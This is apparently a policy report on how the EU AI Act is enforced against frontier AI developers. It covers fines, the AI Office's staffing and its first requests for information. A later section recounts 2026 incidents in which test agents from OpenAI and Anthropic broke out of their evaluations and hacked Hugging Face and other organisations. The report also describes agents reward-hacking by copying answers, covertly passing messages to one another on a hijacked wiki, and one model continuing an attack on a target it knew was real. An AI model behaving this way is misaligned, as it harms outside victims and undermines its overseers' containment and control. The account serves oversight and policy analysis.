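The Commission has less power to question people. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* points out that it can conduct interviews and inspections only when it acts as a market surveillance authority, a body that polices products on sale. Since the 2026 amendments to the Act, the AI Office has had that role for AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and Mondaq explains that it can inspect premises and interview people in those cases. The Office may therefore have more power to question people about a chatbot than about the model that runs it.

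The Commission can also issue a corrective order, which the Act calls a request for measures. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows three kinds. The Commission can tell a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties. It can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Read literally, this leaves a gap, because the Commission cannot simply order a company whose safety testing looks careless to follow Article 55. It has to evaluate the model first, unless it goes straight to a fine or a restriction on sales.

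A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make those commitments binding and close the case, as it often does in competition cases. It can reopen the case if the provider breaks them.

The procedural rules let the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if a breach seems likely at first sight and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The rules have been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Article 93 does not mention interim measures, so a developer might argue in court that the Commission cannot give itself such a power through rules of procedure. If the power survives, it is the one best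 suited to this market, because leading models keep their lead for only weeks.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can, as a last step, fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, mishandles a request for information, ignores a corrective measure or refuses access for an evaluation. Article 101 sets one maximum for all four offences, although Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1 per cent of turnover, for failures over information and access. The 1 per cent limit that Mondaq describes applies to AI systems rather than models.

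This single maximum weakens corrective orders. A developer ordered to withdraw a model loses sales only if it obeys, and the penalty for disobeying is another fine. Suppose a developer with steady revenue earns a quarter of it in the EU. A fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover equals 12 per cent of its European revenue, or about 44 days of European sales. If it paid that fine once and kept selling for longer than that, it could lose less than it would by obeying. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which would accumulate until the company obeyed, but does not set a rate for them. A large company is still unlikely to defy an order openly, because banks and public bodies would hardly keep buying a model that the Commission had ordered off the market.

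### A cap based on last year's revenue

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 per cent cap applies once turnover passes €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30 per cent of its turnover, while the cap for a large company with steady revenue is about eleven days of revenue.

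A growing company has less to fear, because it pays a fine based on last year's revenue out of this year's. If its revenue has tripled, the cap equals less than four days of current revenue instead of eleven.

Anthropic's annual revenue run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, so a fine in 2026 could be at most $270 million. By the end of July 2026, the run rate had passed $65 billion, according to a source cited by Reuters. That is about $178 million a day, so when the Commission's powers began, the largest fine it could impose on Anthropic was worth about a day and a half of the company's revenue.

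Even $270 million overstates the cap, because the Act uses turnover for the whole year and Anthropic earned much less in the early months of 2025 than at the end. The prospectus figures in the previous section imply revenue of about $2.6 billion for the first nine months. If Anthropic earned revenue at the year-end rate throughout the last quarter, its total for the year was about $4.8 billion and the cap is about $144 million, which is less than one day's revenue at the July rate.

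A later decision greatly changes the sum. If "preceding" means the year before the Commission's decision, as it does in EU competition law, a fine imposed in 2027 would depend on Anthropic's turnover in 2026. The table assumes that the company keeps its October run rate of $81 billion through the last quarter of 2026 and all of 2027.

| Year of decision | Turnover that counts | Maximum fine | Revenue at the October 2026 rate |
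|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | At most $4.8 billion (2025) | $144 million | 16 hours |
| 2027 | $53 billion (2026) | $1.6 billion | 7 days |
| 2028 | $81 billion (2027) | $2.4 billion | 11 days |

For a company growing this fast, delay raises the maximum fine, even after discounting. At a discount rate of 15 per cent, a $1.6 billion fine one year away is worth $1.4 billion today, almost ten times the fine that the Commission could impose now. The first section treated delay as a benefit to the developer because a fine paid years later is discounted, but waiting lowers the present value of the maximum only when turnover grows by less than the discount rate.

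This means the lag in the cap protects developers mainly from quick fines. A developer that expects a decision in two or three years should compare the cost of a safeguard with a fine whose cap depends on its future turnover, which it hopes will be very large. Slow enforcement still isn't good policy, because the public is exposed to the danger in the meantime.

The previous section roughly estimated that a day's delay costs OpenAI $33 million. If the same figure holds for Anthropic, the $144 million maximum fine would outweigh the cost of a safeguard that takes up to about four days, even if the Commission were certain to catch a breach. The $1.6 billion maximum would outweigh the cost of one that takes about seven weeks, or about five days if the chance of detection were one in ten.

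The cap also exposes competitors to very different fines. OpenAI's run rate passed $20 billion in 2025, so its maximum in 2026 is around $600 million, or a little over four days of revenue at its November rate. Christoph calculates a maximum of more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, mostly because of revenue from search advertising and other businesses unrelated to the breach. Google could therefore pay many times as much as Anthropic for the same failure in a competing model.

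The Commission does not usually fine companies the maximum either. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it fined Google €890 million in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. That is less than 0.3 per cent of the turnover implied by Christoph's figure. The same percentage of Anthropic's 2025 turnover is about $14 million, which the company earned in an hour and a half in October. The laws and offences differ, so this is only a rough guide to what the Commission might do. But Article 101 requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and the Court of Justice can increase, reduce or cancel them.

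### The people who do the work

A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams. The regulation and compliance team had 34 and the AI safety team had 38, so about half the office worked directly on the rules for models. Other counts from the same summer differ slightly. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis, 2026) gives 71 for the two teams together, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 for the evaluation unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that more than 40 people worked on safety, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

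The two teams have a little over two people for each of the 30 or more companies that the Commission questioned in August. The same staff also have to read risk assessments and incident reports, answer complaints, prepare cases against companies with well-funded legal departments, and supervise the chatbots that the 2026 amendments added to their work. The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it can examine the most advanced models without relying on what their developers tell it.

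The Commission proposed 38 more posts for 2027, which would bring the two teams to about 110 people if all the new staff joined them. The posts depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Negotiators had agreed on the Council of the European Union's *Joint text on the general budget of the European Union* (2026) by mid-November, but it is unclear whether the final budget kept all 38 posts.

Outsiders think the office needs many more staff. Before the duties began, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued that the compliance and safety units alone should have at least 200 people. According to Christoph, a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even with every new post, the two teams would have just over half of Voss's number and about two thirds of Pour Demain's. Neither number is based on how many breaches an extra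 inspector would find, so both are better treated as informed opinions than as required minimums.

The EU could afford a much bigger AI Office, but its rigid pay scales make it harder to pay any one specialist what a developer would. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published in autumn 2025, found Commission job advertisements offering between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, lightly taxed. Technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. Salaries for 38 people at the top of the Commission's range would cost about $4.6 million a year, which Anthropic earned in half an hour in October.

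The AI Office's staff must be EU citizens, and there is political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Europe has few specialists in advanced AI, and many of them have moved to the United States or prefer London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs in the meantime. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant in autumn 2025. By the end of July 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford.

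The office's pay and nationality rules make it hardest to hire the staff who would be most useful. A lawyer can check whether a training summary exists, but deciding whether a developer's tests would have revealed a dangerous capability takes people who understand how companies train and test such models. The office has still recruited some of them, including early members of the safety unit who came from Oxford, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute.

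### More staff and no powers in London

The UK government set up the British institute in 2023 to study the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. In August 2025 the institute had about 250 people, including about 90 technical staff, while the AI Office had just over 125 people. Transformer reports initial funding of £100 million for the institute and €46.5 million for the AI Office, citing the Center for Future Generations.

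The institute's founders freed it from much of the civil service's bureaucracy. It pays technical staff more than ordinary civil servants and can hire people of nearly any nationality for many roles. Its hires include Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025.

The institute has no law to enforce. It cannot fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model, and it needs the developer's cooperation to get inside access. If its researchers find a dangerous flaw, they can tell the company and the government, and publicity may then push the company to act. In the inequality from the first section, better testing raises the chance of discovery, p, but F remains zero, so any pressure on the developer comes from L, the other losses that follow when people learn of the flaw.

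The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI Office, because the institute can concentrate on research while the Office's staff spend much of their time on guidelines, correspondence and legal procedure. But it does show that a government can hire quickly in this field. The EU could copy the institute's higher pay and open recruitment by changing its staff rules, without amending the AI Act. The procedural rules also allow it to hire outside experts for particular evaluations, but the Commission must check each expert's ties to developers over at least the previous 12 months, which may rule out some of the people who know the models best.

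### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining them, when it requested information from AI companies. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late, because Virkkunen confirmed the requests in an interview published on 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A Commission spokesman also confirmed them that day to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, which is quoted in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*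 (2026).

The Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, which it did not name. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the letters "simple requests for information" and said that dialogue with all the companies continued, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*.

The Commission sent two sets of questions. The first, on safety and security, went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, and how they protect the buildings and computers that hold it. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in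 close dialogue with them.

The second set concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had failed to publish a training summary or had ignored informal enquiries about copyright. In January 2026 Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* had already described disclosures by several major developers as vague. Some companies may not have had to comply yet, since models released before August 2025 have until 2027. The rest had apparently neglected one of the simplest duties in the Act for a year, during which the Commission could not fine them.

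A company that does not answer a Commission request for information does not necessarily risk a fine immediately. According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company if it does not answer that one. Article 91 obliges providers to supply the information the Commission requests, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so, without mentioning a second request. The Commission could presumably drop this extra step if companies used it to gain time.

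Arab 48 reports that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies, some of them from Chinese companies. The Commission also sent OpenAI and Anthropic separate questions that month about break-ins by their models.

The office sent its copyright requests to the companies that had not cooperated, which takes few staff and rewards those that had. For safety, it also left out some companies that were already talking to it. This saves effort, but a developer can talk readily with the office and still have poor safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell which companies the Commission left out or how thoroughly it had questioned them beforehand.

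The office can also learn of breaches through the separate channels it opened for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers who work with AI providers and for companies that build on a provider's model. These companies could be especially useful, because a firm whose product malfunctions due to a fault in the underlying model has both the evidence and a commercial reason to complain. Whistleblowers can report what happens inside a developer before it launches a model.

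### How long a case may take

The Commission's first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives an idea of how long the Commission may need to reach a contested decision. The law's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X that December and fined it €120 million in December 2025, almost two years later, in a decision that settled only part of the case.

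If the Commission opened proceedings against a frontier developer in early 2027 and worked at the same pace, it would reach a decision in early 2029. At the median rate since 2024, the best model would be replaced about fifteen times during those two years. An appeal could delay the final outcome further.

Some features of the AI Act should make its cases quicker. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond, but it can set a deadline of as little as 21 days and limits the written reply to 50 pages, excluding evidential annexes. Formal steps like these could fit into a few months. The rest of the time goes to investigation and argument, which depend on staff. Christoph notes that the team behind the Digital Services Act was larger and had years of experience with competition cases, so the AI Office could easily be slower.

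The procedural rules do not require the Commission to act quickly. It can impose a fine up to five years after a breach ends, and each request for information, dialogue or other investigative step restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten. Court proceedings pause the limitation period. These long periods prevent a developer from escaping a fine by delay, which matters when the office has few staff, but they also allow the Commission to put off difficult cases.

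The X case is most useful as a guide to the kind of breach that developers are most tempted to commit, such as cutting short a risk assessment to launch before a rival. In that situation, no visible harm has occurred, the parties disagree about what the duty requires, and the Commission would have trouble showing that the danger was urgent. The case is a poor guide to an emergency, in which the Commission could use interim measures.

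### Dialogue first or penalties early

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" between the AI Office and developers. The Commission has held these dialogues since August 2025 and planned to continue and perhaps intensify them after its powers began. It would use formal powers where the dialogues proved insufficient.

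There are good reasons for this. The rules are new, most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, and nobody yet knows exactly what an adequate risk assessment looks like. Engineers may explain a weakness more openly in a meeting than their lawyers would in a formal reply. A developer can also change a test within days of a conversation, while a fine might come two years after launch. The office has 72 people working on these rules, so each case it avoids leaves them time to examine another model.

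Before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to the Commission asking it to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months, a period ending in early February 2027, were likely to influence enforcement for years. She wanted the office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models and not to wait for a major incident. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, has also urged the office to use its powers more actively.

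Their argument depends on what developers expect. Companies are deciding now how much to spend on compliance, and if they believe the Commission will always offer another meeting, their estimate of p will be low whatever the Act allows. An early fine would raise that estimate for every developer, including those that were not fined. The fine would not need to be large to have this effect, which is fortunate given the low cap on any fine for Anthropic in 2026. It would also cause political problems, since President Trump has already threatened the EU over its fine on Google.

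Christoph's account of the Digital Services Act supports a middle position. The Commission fined no platform in the first year of its early cases, but he says companies took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission open proceedings and publish preliminary findings. He does not measure the change. If he is right, the visibility of enforcement matters as well as the size of the penalty. The August requests were weak in this respect because rivals and customers cannot react to a request without knowing which company received it. Secrecy is reasonable before the Commission has found any fault, but it makes almost no use of L, the reputational part of the deterrent.

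The copyright requests are the clearest evidence so far of how well dialogue works without penalties. They went to companies that, after a year of friendly contact, still had not published a simple document or had not answered the Commission's informal questions. Dialogue may have worked much better with the leading developers, which signed the Code and have more at stake in Brussels, but those discussions are confidential and the Commission has not published a list of the changes they produced.

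Fining a company for failing to publish a training summary would be a sensible first case. The Commission could prove the breach from the company's own website, using few of its scarce technical staff. But the fine would tell frontier developers little about their chance of being penalised for inadequate safety testing. To raise that chance, the office would have to evaluate a leading model, conclude that the developer's precautions were inadequate and defend that conclusion against the people who built the model.

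## The AI agent break-ins of 2026: what authorities learned, when, and what they did

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had entered other organisations' computer systems. The disclosures gave the AI Office its first chance to judge whether a leading developer's precautions had been adequate, largely using evidence the developers had published.

Both companies were measuring how well their models could hack. Developers run such tests to learn how dangerous a model is. During the tests they switch off some of the safeguards that the customer version has, because those would hide what the model can do. The agents were supposed to attack simulated targets.

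### What the agents did

On the weekend of 11 July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI (2026) said in its first announcement that the agents had been looking for the answers to their test. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure.

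Two OpenAI models took part, the commercial GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype that did most of the work. OpenAI's training may have encouraged the behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes an agent that got into a program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward for completing the task.

Anthropic's incidents happened because a misunderstanding with Irregular, a firm that runs tests for it, left its models connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 test runs led to break-ins at three organisations. In the most serious case, the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data.

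Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, but a newer research model stopped. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't act as their developers intend. That distinction matters to engineers, but a regulator would want to know why nobody had checked the connection in either case.

OpenAI's agents also took over a disused German-language wiki for two months in the spring and wrote about 18,000 posts there, mostly to pass messages to one another. In May the company's models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software components. Meta and Google later disclosed that their models had entered outside systems during tests.

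### Who noticed, and when

The table gives the dates for the four incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When an authority was told | When the public learned | Formal action by 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Saw agents reach the internet in late May; linked them to Hugging Face on 20 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July; OpenAI told the Commission around 20–21 July | Break-in on 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Subpoena from Alabama in August; Commission request in October |
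| Anthropic models enter three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | Anthropic told the Commission between 23 and 30 July | 30 July | Commission request in October |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Spring | Weeks before 5 September | OpenAI reported it to the Commission on an undisclosed date | By 5 September | Possibly covered by the October request |
| OpenAI agents reach RubyGems | May | Unclear | OpenAI missed the required report | By 21 September | Possibly covered by the October request |

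The dates when the Commission learned of the first two incidents are partly inferred. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) quotes an official as saying that both companies informed the Commission before going public. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible and announced it the next day, so the Commission had about a day's notice. Anthropic could have given it a week's notice at most.

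OpenAI had two opportunities to stop its agents before they attacked Hugging Face. An internal team saw them reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the attack. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents moving around OpenAI's network, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue.

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself. It announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the breach that same day, not yet knowing that it was involved. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out after it asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel some stolen credentials it had come across, and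 Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because of the break-in.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own records two days later. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. If Hugging Face had been less alert, OpenAI might have taken much longer to identify its agents' attack, and Anthropic would have had less reason to look for break-ins that were already up to three months old. Outside researchers discovered the takeover of the wiki.

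No authority detected any of these incidents first. Four cases are too few to estimate p, the chance that a breach is found and punished, and the sample is biased because it omits incidents that nobody discovered. But the cases do show that p depended in 2026 on a victim with a good security team, curious outsiders, and developers' willingness to search their own records and publish the results. Most organisations have weaker security teams than Hugging Face, so victims are unlikely to detect breaches reliably.

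People at OpenAI knew in May that agents were getting out, so an employee could have alerted the authorities earlier. The Commission has a confidential tool for such reports, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

Outsiders also depend heavily on OpenAI's account of the early events. Fortune (2026) reports that the company asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but only of events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June, which are the most important evidence of whether OpenAI was careless. OpenAI disclosed those warnings in its own report, against its own interest, but a regulator would still need the original alerts and messages to judge what the staff knew when they let the test continue.

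### When the reporting clock starts

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code of Practice, which both companies signed, sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

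Whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline for reporting the Hugging Face incident depends on when the five days began. If they began on 20 July, when OpenAI realised what its agents had done, it reported within about a day. If it should have realised from the 27 June alert that agents were attacking outside systems, it was weeks late. Anthropic's five days, counted from 24 July, ended on 29 July, the day before its public announcement, so its private briefing may have been just in time. However, a briefing may not count as a formal report, and officials were still expecting more information from both companies on 31 July.

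A deadline that runs from discovery gives a developer little reason to look for incidents promptly. A company that reviews its test records every day will often have to report, while a company that reviews them once a year can report an incident eleven months after it happened and still meet the deadline. The Commission could reduce this problem by treating thorough monitoring as a separate duty under Article 55 and asking when a competent developer would have noticed the incident.

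The wiki incident fits the deadlines even less well because the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so it is unclear whether either deadline applied. OpenAI treated the episode as misalignment rather than as a security incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September. The company explained that neither it nor the wider AI community had "a clear standard for how to report misalignment" (Euronews, 2026).

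That explanation is a reasonable one for not telling the public, but a weaker one for not telling the Commission, which had published a template for incident reports in November 2025. According to act legal, a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, so an early and uncertain one should carry little legal risk. OpenAI eventually reported the wiki incident. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the report had arrived but would not say when, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was late.

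According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), OpenAI did not file the report that the Act required in the RubyGems case, and the Commission has acknowledged this.

Customers did not visibly punish either company for the break-ins. OpenAI's sales jumped after it launched GPT-6 in September, and Anthropic's run rate kept climbing through October. Both might have grown faster without the bad publicity. But L, the loss a developer suffers when a breach becomes known, was evidently small compared with the value of a better model, so a regulator cannot count on publicity to deter developers as a fine would.

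### From talks to formal questions

On 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, its officials said they were in contact with both companies and would see whether they needed to follow up "more formally". In August the Commission sent developers general requests for information that included a question about containment. Virkkunen later said the question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

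In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, and a Commission spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the panel's page. Virkkunen mentioned incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico, which also reports that the AI Office followed the panel's advice in sending its next requests.

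Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made those requests public on 14 October. It reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Constantin (2026) repeats this account in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* but notes that her publication had not independently verified it. Virkkunen had not named the companies in her speech in Dublin on 14 October.

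The Commission asked the companies how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. KultureGeek reports that the Commission sent two requests to each company and received the replies on 24 November, about six weeks after the requests became public. The Commission was still asking these basic questions almost three months after the first disclosure. Whether it has a case depends partly on whether European organisations were affected, as the legal dispute below shows.

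On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. These accounts can both be true, since the Commission may have planned proceedings without formally deciding to open them. As of that date, it had not opened proceedings, imposed a penalty or publicly accused either company of a breach.

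By then 136 days had passed since OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 and GPT-6.2. The delay was due partly to the thin staffing described in the previous section and partly to the Commission's decision to ask for documents on a voluntary basis before demanding them. That decision made some sense in July, when the Commission could not yet fine anyone for a poor answer. By late August it had that power and was already using it to ask about training summaries.

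Opening proceedings would start the procedure that can end in a fine, but would not in itself restrict either company's models. It would also name the companies publicly and could worsen the quarrel with President Trump over EU action against American firms.

### Subpoenas in America and a question in Australia

American states made formal demands before the Commission did. Fifteen of them told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena in late August, about five weeks after the company's announcement. A subpoena can compel a company to hand over internal messages and alerts that it would not volunteer. It does not establish that the company broke any law, and LawAI explains that the state laws requiring AI developers to report incidents arguably did not cover this one.

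Hugging Face had also gone to law enforcement, but computer-crime laws usually require intent, which is hard to show when nobody told the agents to attack a real company. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. He has called for a law requiring companies to publish what their engineers asked an agent to do and what the agent then did.

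The agents also targeted Australian websites. An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the case came up at a parliamentary inquiry. Under Australia's Privacy Act, a court can fine a company A$50 million or more, depending on its turnover, for a serious interference with privacy if the case involves personal information. A fine of A$50 million would be less than half a day's revenue for OpenAI.

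### Does the AI Act cover a model in testing?

The Commission's case depends on whether the AI Act applied to the models. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development activity on a model before the company places it on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. OpenAI says it never intended to release the prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in. Read literally, these provisions put the prototype outside the Act, so OpenAI would have had no duty under Article 55 to assess or report the risks it posed.

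Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

The Commission has given two answers that are hard to reconcile. It told Soares that a provider's duties cover a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". But a Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing. The official said the Act starts to apply if a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

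The official's theory makes practical sense, because an accident outside the laboratory harms people whether or not the model is for sale, but the Act's text gives it little support. A company places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and an agent that breaks into a server has not been supplied to the server's owner. The Act's definition of systemic risk does mention an effect on the EU market, but that definition describes which dangers count and does not extend the Act to models that the exemption excludes.

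The official has a better argument in the last sentence of the exemption, under which testing in real-world conditions is not exempt. Once an agent was working on Hugging Face's servers, the test had plainly left the laboratory. But the Act defines real-world testing as the planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, carried out to collect data on whether the system meets the rules. An accidental break-in does not fit that definition, although a court might read the exemption narrowly because it is meant to protect research that stays contained.

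The whole-life theory has more support. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the *development* of their models, as well as from their sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect if the rules covered nothing before launch. Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen during training.

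This works well for a model that a company later sells, because at launch the company becomes answerable for its risk assessment, which should have covered the dangers of training and testing. But the definition excludes a prototype that is never released. A developer could therefore run its most capable and least controlled model internally for years without any obligations to the AI Office, even though that model may endanger outsiders more than a finished product would. If the courts accept this reading of the definition, only an amendment can bring such models under the Act.

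### Cases that avoid the dispute

The Commission can build a case without the prototype, because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the Hugging Face attack, and Opus 4.7, which Anthropic sells, carried out one of the break-ins by Anthropic's models. If a model on the market turns out to be able to attack a real company unprompted, its provider has to reconsider whether its risk assessment is still right. The companies could reply that customers use a version with more safeguards. That would be a good answer about customers' use of the model, but it would do little to address the risks of development, which Article 55 mentions separately.

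Bloomberg's sources describe a similar approach, which would treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The breach would be the poor assessment, with the break-in as evidence of it. OpenAI's decision to continue the test after the 27 June alert would matter greatly, because the Commission can fine companies for negligent as well as intentional breaches.

A case might also rest on OpenAI's own security. Providers must protect their models and the infrastructure that holds them, and OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud. If that part held models already on sale, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, the research exemption would do little to help the company.

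The failure to report the RubyGems incident would be the easiest to prove, since the Commission knows whether it received a report. OpenAI could still argue that the incident was not serious. The Act reserves that word for events such as deaths, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights, and no harm on that scale is known to have followed from the contact with RubyGems. The Code's wording on cybersecurity breaches may fit the incident better than the Act's, but the Code is voluntary, and breaking it is not automatically an offence.

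All of the break-ins happened between April and July 2026, when the duties were in force but the Commission could not yet impose fines for breaches. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that a fine for that period would be retroactive. The Commission would be safer relying on failures that continued after its power to fine began on 2 August, such as an unreported incident or an unrevised risk assessment. The question about changes since the summer therefore matters, because the answers would show what the companies did once penalties were possible.

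OpenAI published the warnings it had missed, and Anthropic searched for break-ins that the victims had not noticed. If the Commission fined them mainly on that evidence, the next developer might search less carefully and publish less. A safe harbour for companies that find and disclose their own breaches would limit this effect. Anthropic would have a strong case for protection because it stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs. OpenAI's case is more mixed, given the wiki and RubyGems.

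### What an order could still change

Changing how the companies run their tests may matter more than fining them. An order to withdraw the prototype would have no effect, because OpenAI deactivated it in July and barred its researchers from using it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can always say they have fixed the fault or moved to another model. He wants regulators to check whether companies keep their commitments under the Code, and he suggests restricting models' access to the internet until the safety problems are solved.

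Fixing the flaw that the agents used is not enough either. Küsters, quoted in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* from the European think tank cep, argues that the important question is whether a system can return to the same behaviour by another route. To answer it, the AI Office's own evaluators would have to test how the company contains its models. A company could also offer binding commitments on containment to close the case, and the office could then enforce them for models that OpenAI and Anthropic have not yet built. But a commitment limited to models on the market would not cover the kind of model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

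## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's frontier AI law applies to models based on the computing power used to train them, whether or not they are sold. This largely avoids the trouble the European Commission may have in applying the AI Act to a model that its developer never sells. But developers have to report only very serious incidents, and the penalties are tiny compared with their revenue. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' break-ins, it used much older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

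### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The act (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. The main duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

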